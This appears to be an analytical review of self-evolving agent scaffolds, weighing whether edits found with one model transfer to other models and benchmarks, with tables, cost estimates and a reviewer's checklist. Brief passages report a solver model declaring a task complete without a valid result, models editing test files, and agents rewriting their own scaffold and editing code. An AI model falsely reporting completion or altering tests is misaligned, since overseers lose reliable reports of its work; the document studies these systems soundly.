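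The editor reads the solver's logs and writes *skills*, which are files of instructions the solver can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas, the editor can also change the prompt and the memory. Each task is scored before the editor sees any logs from it, so a skill can't contain the answer to the task that tests it. The earliest tasks therefore run with an almost unedited scaffold, so the measured gains are smaller than the finished scaffold's would be.

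The choice of editor made little difference, changing the average gain by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. With three solvers and seven editors, the average gain ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. The smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked first on SkillsBench. For one SkillsBench task, which involved counting jobs in an event log, it wrote a skill with the same five steps as Claude Opus 4.6's, and either skill raised the solver's score from 0.67 to 1.

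That finding may hold only for editors that write skills and other text. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* let each model rewrite all the code of its own scaffold, without testing whether an edit helped. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deletes old parts of long conversations. The deletions removed information it needed, so its runs became longer. Luna wrongly attributed the extra length to pointless repetition and, over three more rounds, cut the amount of text kept after a deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%, and the average score fell to 9.2 points below the seed scaffold's. A bad skill can do less damage because the solver may never load it.

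The choice of solver mattered far more. The table gives each solver's gain, in percentage points, with the best of three editors. The third column is an estimate from the formula above, not a result from the study, and assumes that the edits broke 5% of each model's successes.

| Solver | SWE-bench seed score | SWE-bench gain | Failures rescued if q = 5% | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
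| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 26% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 23% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 17% | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 24% | 3.6 | 5.8 |

(Taking the best of three editors flatters the solvers somewhat. Two of the three lowered Haiku's score on SWE-bench.)

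On SWE-bench, models of middling strength gained the most. Lin, Wu and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling, and the calculation supports this. Under the 5% assumption, the edits fixed about the same share of failures for Opus as for Qwen3-235B, although Opus gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-235B gained 19.3. Only Qwen3-32B differs greatly. It failed 96% of the tasks with the seed, so it had the most room to improve, but the edits fixed hardly any of its failures.

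Lin, Wu and colleagues looked for the reason in the SkillsBench logs. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its runs, against about 96% for the two largest Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the solver's identity hidden, then judged whether the solver had followed the skills it loaded. Among runs that loaded a skill, Qwen3-32B followed the skills in 14% and Opus in 76%. Qwen3-32B therefore followed a skill in under 4% of all its runs, and Opus in 72%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time.

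Weak models also followed the instructions less closely as a run went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

In two failed runs, Qwen3-32B did not use an available skill correctly. In one, the model picked the right skill but put the loading request in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts only one action per message, so it rejected the request and the model never received the skill. In the other, a skill for turning essays into an audiobook listed several speech programs to try in order. The first attempt failed because of a missing file. The model never tried the other programs, and nine turns later it declared the task complete without a valid recording.

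The first problem is arguably a fault of the interface, since a more tolerant parser would have loaded the skill. The second is a weakness of the model that no parser could fix.

The loading rates don't fully support this explanation because they come from SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. The large gap between the two groups of models is on SWE-bench, for which Lin, Wu and colleagues give no loading rates. Each solver also had a scaffold built from its own logs, so a model that solves 4% of its tasks gives an editor few successes to learn from. Running Qwen3-32B with the scaffold evolved for Opus would show whether the model or the scaffold accounts for the gap.

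Xia and colleagues offer a useful way to read such logs. They write the effect of an edit as

effect = a × v,

where a is the share of runs in which the edit does anything and v is the average change in success in those runs. They use it for moving a scaffold to new tasks, but it works for new models too. An edit that acts in 40% of runs and raises success there by 20 percentage points adds 8 points overall. If a weaker model triggers it in only 10% of runs, it adds 2. It also adds 2 if the model triggers it as often as before but gets only 5 points out of it. Qwen3-32B's main problem was a low a, and Qwen3-235B's a low v.

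Counting a is easy when the edit is a tool or a skill, because the log records each use. Rejected calls need a separate count, because they point to a formatting problem that the testers of both scaffolds may be allowed to fix. Estimating v requires comparing runs that have the edit with runs that lack it. Comparing runs that used a tool with runs that didn't would be misleading, because a model may use the tool mostly on hard tasks.

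### Edits that a newer model no longer needs

A strong model may use an edit easily and still gain nothing, because it already does what the edit was meant to produce. SICA, from Robeyns and colleagues, is an early case. Its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly from 17% to 53% over 14 rounds of edits, and was 27% one round before the peak.

A second run used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The edits improved the agent's scores little. The agent started at an average of 76% on the two sets. Its sub-agent o3-mini, run alone at high effort, scores 87% and 79%, an average of 83%. If the sub-agent ran at the same effort inside the agent, the full agent started about 7 points below o3-mini alone.

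SICA's edits added aids such as a step-by-step reasoning procedure and a checker for mathematical answers. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids interrupt the reasoning of a model like o3-mini, which learned to reason in training without such a scaffold. They did not test this by removing the aids while keeping the delegation to o3-mini unchanged, so the flat scores could equally come from the limited room for improvement.

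Developers report similar experiences after model upgrades. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its limit on text length, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold reset the conversation by handing the task to a fresh session with a written summary. According to besthub.dev's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could rely on automatic shortening of the conversation instead of resets.

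Anthropic has also described a multi-agent scaffold for building complete applications. *How Anthropic’s Harness Keeps Long‑Running AI Agents on Track*, on besthub.dev, reports that with Opus 4.6 the developers stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The model then worked on a music production program for about four hours without a break, at a cost of $124. The developers kept the separate evaluator, which still found faults such as timeline segments that users could not drag. The upgrade therefore made one part of the scaffold unnecessary but left another useful.

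Accounts like these help identify parts of a scaffold that a new model may no longer need, but developers' impressions can be wrong. They can check by running the new model with and without the part on the same tasks. If the scores match and the version without it costs less, they can remove the part.

Redundancy is easiest to see in the logs of the target model's runs with the *seed* scaffold. Suppose an edit makes the agent run the project's tests before it finishes. If the source model's seed runs ended without tests 60% of the time and the target's only 5% of the time, the edit can help few of the target's runs. With the evolved scaffold, the target's logs may then show the tests running twice in a row. This uses extra time and tokens, and near a time limit it can turn a success into a failure.

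### Tools, control code and written advice

Some edits may travel better than others. Lin, Liu and colleagues, who evolved their scaffold on Terminal-Bench, argue that factual structure in a scaffold transfers across tasks and models while strategy written as prose does not. They base this partly on an experiment that put one part of the evolved scaffold at a time into the seed:

| Part added to the seed | Score with GPT-5.4 | Change in points |
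|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | 5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | 3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| Everything | 77.0% | 7.3 |

The tool is a 1,364-line replacement for the plain shell. It also shows the model any requirements it finds in files near each command. The middleware, which is code that runs between the model's steps, stops the agent from finishing until the agent has made a final check. The system prompt gained 79 lines of general working rules, some of which make sense only when the other parts are present.

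The memory consists of written lessons and helped the most, so the division between code and prose doesn't fit these numbers well. Unlike the system prompt, the memory contains specific lessons. These are useful on the tasks they came from, and all these scores are from those same 89 tasks. The system prompt lowered the score by about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Most importantly, the experiment used only GPT-5.4, so learning which parts transfer to another model would require repeating it on that model.

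The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin, Liu and colleagues explain that several parts require the same final check, so the full scaffold wastes steps repeating it. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full scaffold scored 53.3%. A model that checks its work unprompted would repeat the check once more, so a full scaffold can transfer worse than some of its parts.

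Their comparison with two older methods that write only text also gives limited evidence about accuracy. After evolving on Terminal-Bench, all the scaffolds ran on SWE-bench Verified, where the two text-only ones scored 74.6% and 74.2%, three and five tasks out of 500 below the seed's 75.2%. The difference in token use is clearer, since the text-only scaffolds used 29% and 11% more tokens than the seed, while the full one used fewer. The model receives advice in the prompt at every call, whether or not the advice is relevant.

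Xia and colleagues have better evidence on what makes advice work on new tasks. Each edit their system makes applies in a certain situation and gives the model a short piece of guidance, such as to compare its tests with the stated requirements. When they replaced the guidance with a fixed correction, the score on the 113 new tasks fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the unedited scaffold's 73.2%. Compared with the unedited scaffold, the fixed corrections turned fewer failures into successes (8.8% of attempts, versus 13.0% with guidance) and far more successes into failures (16.5%, versus 9.7%).

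In another variant, the model received the original guidance at the first opportunity instead of at the right moment. The early guidance rescued almost as many attempts, 12.7%, but broke 13.3%, and the score fell to 72.6%. Both versions of the edits were text, but this one did serious harm while the other helped.

An edit from their search illustrates the difference. The original instruction was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewing model found that a failure can be unrelated to the task, and that a good run had rightly left one alone. The final instruction is to fix failures caused by the agent's own change and report the rest. This wording should also be safer with another model, because it doesn't depend on which mistakes that model makes. Xia and colleagues did not test this, since they ran a separate search for each model.

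Code can be as specific to one model as advice is. Luna's limit of 48,000 characters was set in code, as were the time limits that Lin, Liu and colleagues fitted to one reasoning setting of GPT-5.4. A model with a different speed or text limit may need different values, so testers should check for such numbers before moving a scaffold.

Fixing crashes can produce a huge gain or none. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved scaffold cut off very long command output. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of search questions not used in the evolution run, the seed scaffold's searches sometimes returned tens of millions of characters, and 65 tasks crashed. The evolved scaffold solved 57 of those 65, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the four other new benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points.

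Those scores all come from one model, but the same would happen between models. A model that writes narrower searches would rarely crash with the seed, so it would gain little from the repair. A tester can check for this quickly by sorting failed runs into crashes, timeouts and wrong answers. If most of the source model's gain came from fixing crashes and the target model rarely crashes with the seed, the tester can expect a small gain before running the evolved scaffold.

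### Models trained inside a scaffold

Some models are trained in a particular scaffold and may do worse in any other. For example, the CoTrace checkpoint lost 10 points in another group's scaffold, mostly on tasks where it submitted no fix.

DeepSWE-preview scored higher in the scaffold it was trained in at one temperature but not at another. Its developers made it by training Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues tested it there and in nano-agent, a scaffold none of their models had been trained in. At the recommended temperature, it scored 3.0 points higher in R2E-Gym. At temperature zero, it scored 19.2% in R2E-Gym and 20.4% in nano-agent.

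A fair test of training fit also needs scores from the model before that training. At temperature zero, the original Qwen3-32B scored 22.3% in R2E-Gym and 16.4% in nano-agent, a difference of 5.9 points. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in R2E-Gym, scored 1.2 points lower there than in nano-agent. Training fit predicts that the trained model would benefit more from R2E-Gym than the original did. Temperature zero hurts DeepSWE-preview badly, so this comparison isn't good evidence about its training either. Still, a higher score in the scaffold used for training is weak evidence of training fit, because the original model may also score higher there.

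The largest mismatch in their data is for Devstral 2, a model trained for coding agents in general, which scored 28.6 points lower in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent. At temperature zero, its R2E-Gym score rose from 35.4% to about 60% when it had five attempts at each task. The model could evidently solve most of the tasks behind the gap, so something in R2E-Gym must often make its runs fail, though the scores alone can't show what.

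Logs usually show whether a model is unused to a scaffold. If it is, they tend to contain malformed tool calls, runs that end early and empty submissions, but the answers the model does submit are right about as often as usual. The CoTrace checkpoints followed this pattern, and changing the format for tool calls may be enough to fix it.

Outsiders rarely know which scaffold a commercial model was trained in, though OpenAI has trained its models on the patch format that Codex uses. Even so, Codex doesn't seem to give GPT-5.6 Sol a large advantage. On five sets of unseen tasks, Sol averaged 60.6% in its own scaffolds, which evolved from a 49-line seed, and 59.6% in Codex. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in Codex than in its own scaffold, but the faulty deletion of old messages accounts for most of the gap.

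### Whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold

If newer models depended less on their scaffolds, transferred gains should shrink with every release. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* recorded predictions in advance and tested this idea with five models and three hand-written scaffolds. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop of reasoning and acting. The second has a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third writes a full plan and then carries it out. The models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times each, with reasoning modes off.

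The measure of dependence is the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. These are the gaps for the three Claude models, in percentage points, after removing runs that failed because of a fault in the provider's interface:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

On the easier questions, the stronger models depended less on the scaffold, as predicted, but on the harder ones the strongest model, Opus, depended on it the most. It solved 56% of the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

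The room left for improvement would explain part of this. Opus already solved about 83% of the easier questions with ReAct, so no scaffold could have added much. On the harder questions, it had room to improve and could use the extra structure. Haiku often could not use that structure. With the plan-first scaffold, Haiku solved only 22.6% of the easier questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.3%.

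The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate, however. It shrinks to 14 points when the provider's faults count as failures, because those faults mainly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Excluding them is fairer to the scaffolds but could also remove some of the harder questions. ReAct also had different tools (a web browser instead of a search function, and no text editor), so any gap involving ReAct may partly reflect the tools.

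The models from other companies don't support a simple rule either. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5, and neither clearly gained from the planner, actor and rater, whereas Haiku and Opus did. Two models from outside the Claude family are too few to tell whether the company matters or just the individual model. People wrote all three scaffolds, so the study also can't show how much of an evolved scaffold's gain would transfer. The results are still a reason to include hard tasks in a transfer test on a strong model, because even a very good scaffold would look useless on easy ones.

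## What a transfer result does and does not establish

After a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, *HarnessCompass* concluded that the search had found "reusable engineering improvements rather than model-specific or task-specific fixes". Getting from a transferred gain to a claim like this, or a stronger one, takes four steps:

1. The evolved scaffold scores higher than the seed on a target model.
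2. The edits themselves therefore help that model, and don't depend on the source model's particular mistakes.
3. They would also help other models, on other kinds of tasks.
4. The system that produced them has become better at improving agents.

A transfer test measures only step 1, and each later step needs its own evidence. *HarnessCompass* tests one target model on one benchmark and reports a gain of 3.4 points on new tasks, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Its ban on task-specific edits makes the conclusion plausible, but the scores alone don't support any step after step 1.

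### Other explanations, and how to test them

A gain on a target model can have causes other than a general improvement, and a scaffold that produces no gain there may still be a good one.

| Result on the target | Possible explanation | Extra test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | The seed was weak | Run a good hand-built scaffold on the target |
| Gain | The evolved scaffold uses more computing | Give the seed enough repeated attempts to match its token use |
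| Gain | The edits contain knowledge about the benchmark | Use new tasks, then a second benchmark |
| Gain | The target shares training data or habits with the source | Add models from other developers, and count how often each makes the mistakes that the edits correct |
| No gain | The target has little headroom | Use harder tasks |
| No gain | The target can't use the additions | Count their use in the logs, then let the control code run them automatically |
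| No gain | The tool-call format doesn't suit the target | Translate the format for both scaffolds and rerun both |
| No gain | The test is too noisy | Add tasks until the interval excludes either zero or a useful gain |

Weak seeds are common. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from a seed with only a shell tool and evolved 24 scaffolds, one for each pairing of eight programming languages with three models. Mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold written by people, beat the evolved scaffold in 10 of the 24 pairings.

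Even a finished product can be a weak baseline. When Xia and colleagues added their evolved edits to Qwen Code, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score rose from 55.8% to 63.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The same model scored 65.5% in mini-SWE-agent without any edits.

Wang and colleagues point out that equal budgets help distinguish a reusable improvement from solutions the agent finds by using extra computing while working on the test tasks.

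Shared habits are harder to rule out, because developers rarely publish their training data. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash shared a habit of editing test files, which clashed with the hidden tests and spoiled correct fixes. In several languages, the first lesson in both models' evolved memory was to leave test files alone. GPT-5-mini's memory had no such rule, apparently because it rarely made this mistake.

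A scaffold moved from Haiku to DeepSeek would therefore probably show a gain, and that gain might look general because the models come from different companies. The same scaffold might not help GPT-5-mini. A close relation to the source model doesn't reliably predict a larger gain either. In the ALFWorld test by Qiu and colleagues, the further-trained version of the source model gained less than a model from another family.

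GPT-5-mini's result also shows why a missing gain can be hard to explain. It was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent, so it had plenty of room to improve, but its own evolved scaffolds hardly helped it in any language. Yang, Yang and colleagues explain that it mostly failed to find the faulty code or write a correct fix, and a rule about working habits can't help with that. But GPT-5-mini also edited its own scaffolds, so it may have edited them poorly. Running it in Haiku's scaffolds would help separate the two explanations.

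Noise can hide a real gain or produce a false one. *VERSE* reran the validation tasks whose results had changed between versions of a scaffold, and half of the changes did not recur.

### Fitting a model and fitting a benchmark

A scaffold can be overfitted to one model, one benchmark, or both, and a test for one kind of overfitting can miss the other. For example, the scaffold that Lin, Liu and colleagues evolved helped three other models on the benchmark it was evolved on, but hardly helped its source model on a different benchmark.

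Xia and colleagues' comparison of four search methods also kept the model and changed the benchmark. All four methods started from mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used the same 300 recorded attempts at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The starting scaffold scored 73.2% on DeepSWE.

| Search method | DeepSWE score | Change in points | New test runs during the search | Tokens used by the search |
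|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | −4.1 | 200 | 798 million |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 0.3 | 1,000 | 4,226 million |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 0.3 | 40 | 389 million |
| TransHarness (their own) | 76.4% | 3.2 | 0 | 133 million |

The Meta-Harness scaffold had gained 2.0 points on its own SWE-bench Pro tasks, but its score fell on DeepSWE with the same model. Because the model didn't change, neither headroom on the target model nor a clash of tool formats between models can explain the difference. If both changes are real, the edits must have suited the SWE-bench Pro tasks better than the DeepSWE tasks.

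The transfer result is uncertain. The gain of 2.0 points amounts to about four more successes in 200 attempts. On DeepSWE, the scaffold turned 43 failures into successes and 57 successes into failures, out of 339 attempts. This difference is not significant at the 5% level, because McNemar's statistic is (57 − 43)²/100 = 1.96, below the required 3.84. Xia and colleagues also tested only one Meta-Harness candidate, which is too few to count as a search. The RRSI scaffold had failed RRSI's own acceptance rule, so a normal RRSI run would not have adopted it.

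Other groups' results point the same way, however. *VERSE* evolved scaffolds on Python tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and tested them on newer tasks in five languages. Meta-Harness gained 5.2 points on new Python tasks and 1.2 on the multilingual set. *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved Meta-Harness scaffolds between two secure programming benchmarks, and scores fell in both directions, from 42.9% to 39.3% and from 46.7% to 36.7%. These percentages are consistent with sets of 28 and 30 tasks, so the drops would be only one task and three tasks. All three groups were developing rival methods, but none found a useful Meta-Harness gain on a second benchmark.

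How different the second benchmark is also matters. Xia and colleagues sorted tasks by application area and measured the distance between two sets as

½ Σ |share in set 1 − share in set 2|,

with the sum running over all areas. The distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 for no overlap. Two random parts of DeepSWE were 0.13 apart on average, while the SWE-bench Pro tasks were 0.70 from DeepSWE. Holding back some tasks from the same benchmark is therefore a much easier test than changing benchmarks.

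A larger task set may reduce fitting to a benchmark. On DeepSWE, TransHarness scaffolds built from 25 and 50 tasks scored 3.2 and 2.4 points below the starting scaffold, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored 1.2 and 3.2 points above it. The trend is as expected, but Xia and colleagues used a somewhat different construction method for the three smaller sets, and none of the changes is large compared with the noise.

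### The Darwin Gödel Machine on a second benchmark

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested each of their best scaffolds on the benchmark it had not evolved on. The one evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the seed. The one evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the seed. They describe this as evidence of "general skill acquisition" rather than overfitting.

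The solver model apparently changed too. The seed's 14.2% on Polyglot is its score with o3-mini (with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 32.0%), and its 20.0% on SWE-bench is its score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each scaffold therefore moved to the other run's model as well as its benchmark. With the earlier transfer tests included, the gains in percentage points are:

| Evolved with | Same model, same benchmark | Other model, same benchmark | Other model, other benchmark | Same model, other benchmark |
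|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench | 30.0 | 10.0 | 14.7 | not reported |
| o3-mini on Polyglot | 16.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 | not reported |

The 14.7-point gain is impressive, with a rough interval of 7 to 22 points, and the scaffold came within four tasks of the one evolved on Polyglot itself. But the evolved scaffold's extra attempts per task could still explain much of the gain.

The 4.5-point gain has an interval from −4 to 13, so it adds little support for general skills. The Polyglot scaffold barely helped Claude on either benchmark, which might mean that it suits o3-mini. The empty cell in that row, for o3-mini on SWE-bench, would help to settle this. A large gain there would suggest that the edits suit the model more than the benchmark.

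### Comparing with a scaffold evolved on the target

Suppose a transferred scaffold adds 2 points on a target model. That is a poor result if a search on the target would have added 12, and an excellent one if such a search would have added 2. The best comparison is therefore with a *native* scaffold, evolved on the target itself from the same seed and with the same search budget. Yang, Yang and colleagues calculate the retained share as

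(transferred score − seed score)/(native score − seed score),

with all three scores from the target. Unlike the retention ratio discussed earlier, which divides by the gain on the source model, this one isn't distorted by a difference in headroom. It too needs a reasonably large gain to divide by, so Yang, Yang and colleagues left out two languages with little or no native gain.

One study tested moves between programming languages, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the solver throughout. Of 20 moves among five languages, 18 produced a gain, but 14 fell short of the native scaffold. The average retained share was 0.63. Each language had only 50 test tasks and one search, so the retained shares for individual moves are rough.

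The worst result was a retained share of −2.30, for a scaffold moved from JavaScript to TypeScript. It included an instruction to run the failing test before submitting, but none to check that the code compiled, because JavaScript needs no compiling. The omission did no harm in C++ and Java, where running a test also builds the project. TypeScript test tools often skip the type check that the grader performs, so the model submitted code that passed its tests and then failed to build.

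Something similar could happen between models. A search gains nothing from adding a rule for a step that its source model already takes unprompted. A target model that needs that rule would then miss the step, and the incomplete scaffold might even steer it away from a better routine.

Yang, Yang and colleagues also condensed the lessons from all languages into ten guidelines, with no build commands or file locations, to see what was portable. The guidelines retained all of the native gain in Go and JavaScript, but the retained share was only 0.68 in Java, 0.65 in C++ and 0.48 in TypeScript. *Harmony Harness* similarly separates out the general part of a scaffold and loads only that part on a new benchmark. On one benchmark, the transferred scaffold scored 70.0%, against 46.7% for the baseline and 76.7% for a native scaffold, a retained share of 0.78. This comparison probably favors the native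 scaffold, because the tasks came from the set used to search for it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't include a search run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Polyglot to compare with the transfer result. If such a search had gained 15 points, the transferred scaffold's gain of 1.3 points would be good evidence that the scaffold suited o3-mini in particular. But there would have been little gain to transfer if the search had also improved the score by only about 1 point.

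A native search takes far more compute than a transfer test, and its result also depends partly on luck. Running one search on one target model is still often worthwhile, preferably on a benchmark that takes little compute, because without it a small transferred gain has too many possible explanations.

### Moving the ability to improve

A transfer test runs a finished scaffold on a new model, and a gain shows that the scaffold works there too. It doesn't show that the scaffold would be better than the seed at producing further improvements on the new model. Testing that requires new searches on that model, some using the evolved scaffold as the editor and others using the seed.

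Both sets of searches should begin by improving the same seed. Otherwise, the evolved scaffold's higher starting score could be mistaken for a better ability to improve. Both sets should also use the same solver model, tasks and token budget, and the final scores should come from new tasks.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to change. In the extended version, a scaffold has one part that solves tasks and another that edits scaffolds, and a run can rewrite both.

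They first ran the system on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. From each of five runs they took one scaffold, chosen for how much its descendants had improved. They then used these scaffolds for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The measure was

imp@50 = test score of the best of 50 new scaffolds − test score of the starting scaffold,

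where a separate set of tasks determined which scaffold was best. The editing part stayed fixed during these searches, so the measure reflects the skill it brought with it.

| Parts carried over | Median imp@50, in points | Range over five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Task-solving part | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Editing part | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 | 54 to 63 |

The editing part clearly makes the difference, since the ranges with and without it are too far apart for luck to explain. The editing part had acquired a log of scores and a memory file with notes on past changes, including a change that had made the paper reviewer too lenient. Transferring only the finished task-solving part would have given a very different impression.

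The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting scaffold scored zero on grading because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so some of the 62 points came from fixing the output. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the same about their paper-review results, but they don't report how a starting scaffold with a working answer format would have scored on grading. The starting scaffold's editing part was also extremely basic, since its whole instruction was to modify any part of the code.

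The advantage mostly disappeared in longer searches. With 200 iterations and the editing part free to change, searches that started from carried-over scaffolds reached a median of 64%, compared with 61% for those that started from the seed, and the difference was not significant. The earlier runs may therefore have given the system a head start without raising its final level.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the editing on all three kinds of task. The solver was GPT-4o for papers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet for robots and o4-mini for grading, so it changed with the kind of task. *Hyperagents* therefore shows that editing skill can carry over to a new kind of task when the editor model stays the same. It doesn't test whether the skill carries over to a different editor model, which might ignore the memory file or need different instructions to use it well.

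A cross-model version would replace Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the editor in both sets of searches. It should also limit tokens rather than iterations, because an evolved editing part may make more model calls in each iteration. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, an ordinary transfer test with 400 attempts on SWE-bench costs about $2,300, while one search from each starting point would together cost about $44,000, so Polyglot would be a more sensible benchmark to start with.

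An editor that rewrites itself does not necessarily get better at editing, even when the model stays the same. *VERSE* compared editors that could rewrite their own tools and notes with otherwise similar editors that could not. The self-editing version produced a better final scaffold in three of eight comparisons and a worse one in the other five.

### What a reviewer can accept

In the table below, "gain" means that the interval for the measured change lies above zero, and "no gain" means that the interval is narrow enough to exclude a useful gain.

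| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Gain on the source model, search tasks only | The scaffold scores higher on these tasks with this model |
| Gain on the source model, new tasks from the same benchmark | The scaffold is better for this model on this kind of task |
| Gain on a target model, search tasks only | The gain isn't limited to the source model, but may be limited to these tasks |
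| Gain on a target model, new tasks | Users of that model would do better with this scaffold than with the seed |
| The same, and it also beats an equal-budget seed and a good hand-built scaffold | The edits add something of their own on that model |
| The same on several unrelated models and a second benchmark | The improvement is general across the range tested |
| No gain on the target, though a native scaffold gains | The scaffold doesn't suit that model |
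| No gain on the target, and none from a native scaffold | This search has little to offer there, and the result is no evidence of fitting to the source |
| Interval includes both zero and a useful gain | None |
| New searches on the target go better with the evolved editor than with the seed, from the same start and at equal cost | The ability to improve carried over to that model |

A hypothetical paper claims that its agent "improved itself in ways that generalize across models". The search used model A, and the smallest useful gain is 3 points. The margins assume that each scaffold is run once and that results differ between scaffolds on 20% of tasks.

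| Model | Tasks | Compared with | Its score | Evolved scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, used in the search | Seed | 48.0% | 64.0% | 16.0 ± 8 |
| A | 600, new | Seed | 50.0% | 57.0% | 7.0 ± 3.6 |
| B | 600, new | Seed | 62.0% | 67.0% | 5.0 ± 3.6 |
| B | 600, new | Seed with an equal budget | 66.0% | 67.0% | 1.0 ± 3.6 |
| B | 600, new | Native scaffold | 69.0% | 67.0% | −2.0 ± 3.6 |
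| C | 600, new | Seed | 71.0% | 70.5% | −0.5 ± 3.6 |
| A | 400, second benchmark | Seed | 40.0% | 41.0% | 1.0 ± 4.4 |

The gain on A is real, but 7 points is a fairer estimate than 16. B also improved, and the interval for its gain stays above zero after correcting for the use of two target models. The scaffold gained 5 points on B, about 71% of the 7 points gained by a search run directly on B. But repeated attempts with the seed did nearly as well, so the edits may add little on B.

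Model C's interval runs from −4.1 to 3.1, which barely includes a useful gain, so that test is inconclusive, as is the second benchmark. No search used the evolved scaffold as an editor on models B or C, so the paper provides no evidence that the ability to improve carried over to either model.

A reviewer could accept the claim that, on new tasks from the same benchmark, the evolved scaffold raised model A's score by about 7 points and model B's by about 5, though on B it was not clearly better than repeated attempts with the seed scaffold. To say more about models in general, the developers should first test more target models, comparing the evolved scaffold on each with the seed scaffold given an equal budget. Adding tasks for A would only make the 7-point estimate more precise.
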